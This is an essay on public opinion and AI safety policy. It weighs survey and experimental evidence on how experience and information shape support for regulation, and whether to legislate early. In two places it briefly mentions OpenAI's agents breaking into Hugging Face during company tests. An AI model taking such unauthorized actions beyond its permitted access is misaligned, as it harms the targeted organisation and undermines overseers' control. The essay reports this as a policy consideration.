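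Outdated impressions could weaken support for safety rules, since people who think chatbots cannot count are less likely to fear that AI will escape human control. Consistent with this, adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation and to recognize the risks of advanced AI. However, the institute campaigns for such regulation, and the correlation may partly reflect people who already worry about AI reading more about it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of the Swedish public, found that people widely expected AI to be used in medicine but thought more transformative developments unlikely. It warns that these expectations could lead governments to invest too little in long-term safety.

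### New users and growing dependence

Fast diffusion means many users are beginners. If the share of working-age people using AI rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, at least about a fifth of today's users (3.7 / 18.8) were not users in early 2025. In South Korea, the same calculation gives at least 36%. The true shares are higher if some early users have quit.

There is little direct evidence that beginners check AI's answers less carefully than experienced users do, although it seems obvious. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, practice protected students only when they learned the correct answers, so experienced users who never get such feedback on political questions may be no safer than beginners. Experience can also mislead people, as it did the frequent ChatGPT user in Russell and colleagues' study who took informal writing as a sign of a human author. Beginners have not yet formed habits of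 checking, and when systems change this fast, the habits of experienced users may be wrong.

Dependence on AI could create voters who oppose any rule that restricts it. Many chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey already thought they were growing too dependent on AI, but dependence is clearest in programming. A firm that relies on agents to write its code would lose output if a regulator suspended them, and it could complain through its trade association. But polls do not yet show such opposition among heavy users, and most safety proposals would leave current models running.

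### What changes opinion

Experience may matter less to policy opinion than information does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans on Mechanical Turk. They randomized whether an algorithm (an "AI boss") or a human assigned each worker's task, whether workers got the task they wanted, which paid three times as much as the other, and whether the task involved reading expert comments that were positive about AI, negative about AI, or about fashion.

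Taking orders from an algorithm affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance, but not whether they wanted governments to use AI in areas such as policing and welfare, even among those disappointed by the algorithm. Reading the expert comments did change the workers' views, and the change persisted when the researchers surveyed them again after the task. This is strong evidence that people do not automatically turn personal experience into political opinion. But the workers had dealt with an algorithm that allocated tasks, at a time before most people had used a chatbot, and the questions were about governments using AI rather than restricting its developers.

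If daily use teaches people little about policy, opinion can stay flat for months and then jump when alarming news arrives. AI's rise in importance to voters in late summer 2026 fits that pattern, though the election campaign may have caused part of it. To shift opinion, news must also be explained in terms people find relevant. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

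Events may have made the larger dangers easier to explain. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 that tested messages about AI risk. The most successful message began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and only then to future catastrophe. It worked with men and women, liberals and conservatives. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so they can help in choosing a message but can't show how many voters it would move.

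### Showing people what AI can do

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

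Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who knew least about the subject moved most.

| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

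The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because it had little room to rise. In a 2023 national poll, 70% had agreed with the same statement. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey did not complete a matching second one. If skeptics left early, the average change is too high. People were asked about their prior familiarity with the subject only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might underrate what they had known. With no control group and no later survey, the experiment cannot distinguish lasting change from politeness to the speaker, who is also an author of the paper.

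*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes with educational material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. By comparison, a third of Kestin and Soares's audience raised their estimates after more than an hour. The gap is most likely due to the method, because people tend to say yes when asked whether material changed their minds, whereas asking the same question before and after shows whether their answers changed.

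Both studies tested arguments, but a demonstration should correct an outdated impression more directly, because people watch a current system do something. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes how software engineers at CivAI demonstrate AI's dangers to legislators without recommending particular policies. CivAI co-founder Hiregowdara wants lawmakers' decisions to reflect "the actual present state of the technology rather than some outdated impression of it". Legislators are a sensible audience because a few dozen of them can decide a bill, but their interest in a demonstration is not evidence that it changed a vote.

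Safe demonstrations also cannot, even in principle, disprove beliefs about how people would handle a dangerous AI. In the LessWrong discussion *Some have delusional optimism about [...]*, one participant gives the example of someone who believes that nobody would be foolish enough to switch on such an AI, or that managers or the government would stop them. The other participant agrees but replies that the practical question is what proportion of decision-makers a demonstration would influence.

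Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a current agent at work, an older chatbot, or an unrelated film, then ask how concerned they are about AI and whether they support specific policies. They should ask again a month later, because a demonstration's effect might fade, as the effect of a conversation with AI mostly does. Comparing the first two groups would show how an outdated impression of AI affects support for safety rules. It might lower support, but it could also raise it if a capable agent impresses people more than it worries them.

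### Whether to legislate before most people have experience

David Collingridge described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but do not know which changes they will need. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

The case for legislating early starts with the difficulty of restricting AI once people depend on it. Programmers have reorganized their work around agents within a year, and each profession that does the same adds an organized group opposed to restrictions. AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October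 2025 (the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. At that pace, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would be regulating systems that nobody had seen when it started.

Waiting might not teach the public much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Voters can use chatbots for years without learning anything about such evidence, and a disclosure law might be the only way to make it public. Waiting for an accident to settle the argument is reckless if the first serious accident could be very large.

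Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and adopting them, and argue that adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and institutions can change. In 2024, by an estimate they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, most harms and benefits arrive with adoption, so society has time to see problems and adapt. Rules written in advance would rest on speculation and on the fears of people who have barely used AI, and could do harm. Strict licensing, for example, could concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone else less able to defend against it.

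Naam's figures on real work and METR's results on judgment support this view. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. But the table of doubling times is a reason for caution, because programmers adopted agents in months. Some dangers also do not depend on adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a company's own tests, with no customers involved. Slow diffusion gives society time to adapt to lost jobs or a flood of fake advertisements, but much less time to prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

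A simple comparison shows what the two sides have to disagree about. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing now, and a 50% chance of being well designed if it does. Its chance of becoming a good law is 20%. If three years of experience would raise the chance of good design to 80%, waiting is better only if the later bill has more than a

0.40 × 0.50 / 0.80 = 25%

chance of passing. The threshold is higher if serious harm could occur in the meantime, and lower if a bad early law would be hard to repeal. The evidence on public opinion favors patience here, because support for regulation barely falls as people use AI more. The evidence on organized interests favors haste, because it takes only a few companies to stop a bill.

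The camps are closer on policy than on forecasts. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared positions with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides backed transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to get better at tracking AI. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if systems that matched people at nearly everything arrived soon. Rules that produce information, such as incident reporting and testing before release, are useful under either forecast because they shorten the period in which governments know too little. Voters seem comfortable with this middle ground. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (June 2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters favored measures for safe deployment over either an outright ban or no rules.

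People who know more about AI tend to want more regulation, so demand for early rules does not seem to come from uninformed fear. But the Harvard audience and the AI boss experiment both suggest that newcomers' views are easy to change. A law passed during a period of public alarm could lose support as quickly as it gained it if an industry campaign gave people new information.

### Measures that could narrow the gap

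From February 2025, the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy among staff. Either way, the people with the least exposure would gain little. Retired people, for example, have no employer to train them.

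Training programs may also be most useful to people who already have some experience, as the short course for intelligence analysts seemed to be. A few sentences of warning just before a political conversation made AI less persuasive, so a well-timed reminder may help more than a long course taken once. Lessons about incentives last longer than lessons about particular flaws, such as clumsy phrasing or distorted hands, which become outdated as models improve. Chatbots will still be able to argue confidently for whatever their instructions require, and their makers will still have interests of their own.

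Staged release means giving a new model to a small group first and to everyone later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, which it released in four increasingly large versions over nine months. The delay gives outside researchers time to find dangers and lets software companies repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. A one-month delay leaves the public only slightly behind on METR's measure, since the longest task AI can complete grows by about a fifth in a month (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21).

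Staged release works against public understanding, though, because ordinary people get the model last. A company could do more to update their impressions by changing its defaults, which is how GPT-5 introduced many free users to reasoning models. A survey of those users could have shown whether using a stronger model made them more or less worried about AI.

Public demonstrations reach people faster than courses, but their audiences are self-selected. Newcomers' views shifted most at the Harvard event, but only 16 of the 89 people in the matched sample had heard little or nothing about the subject. Organizers who want to reach the least exposed would have to go where people gather for other reasons, such as union meetings, churches and libraries.

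Citizens' assemblies solve the problem of selection by inviting people at random, paying for their time and giving them experts to question. Belgium assembled 60 residents over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss European policy on AI. In Britain the organization Connected by Data took eleven members of the public to events around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and helped them write recommendations. Such groups are too small to measure changes of opinion reliably. If 30% of 60 members switched sides on a question and support rose by ten points overall, the margin of error on the rise would be

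1.96 × √((0.30 − 0.10²) / 60) ≈ 14 points

and chance could explain it. Deliberative polls, which question a larger sample before and after discussion, can do better. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It dealt mostly with how chatbots should behave, so it says little about whether people who have had time to think want licensing or liability for developers.

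A citizens' assembly on AI safety law would test the claim that public support for such law rests on uninformed fear. If support held after several days of evidence from both sides, legislators could feel more justified in acting early. The result would do less to protect them at the next election, because most voters would not have attended.
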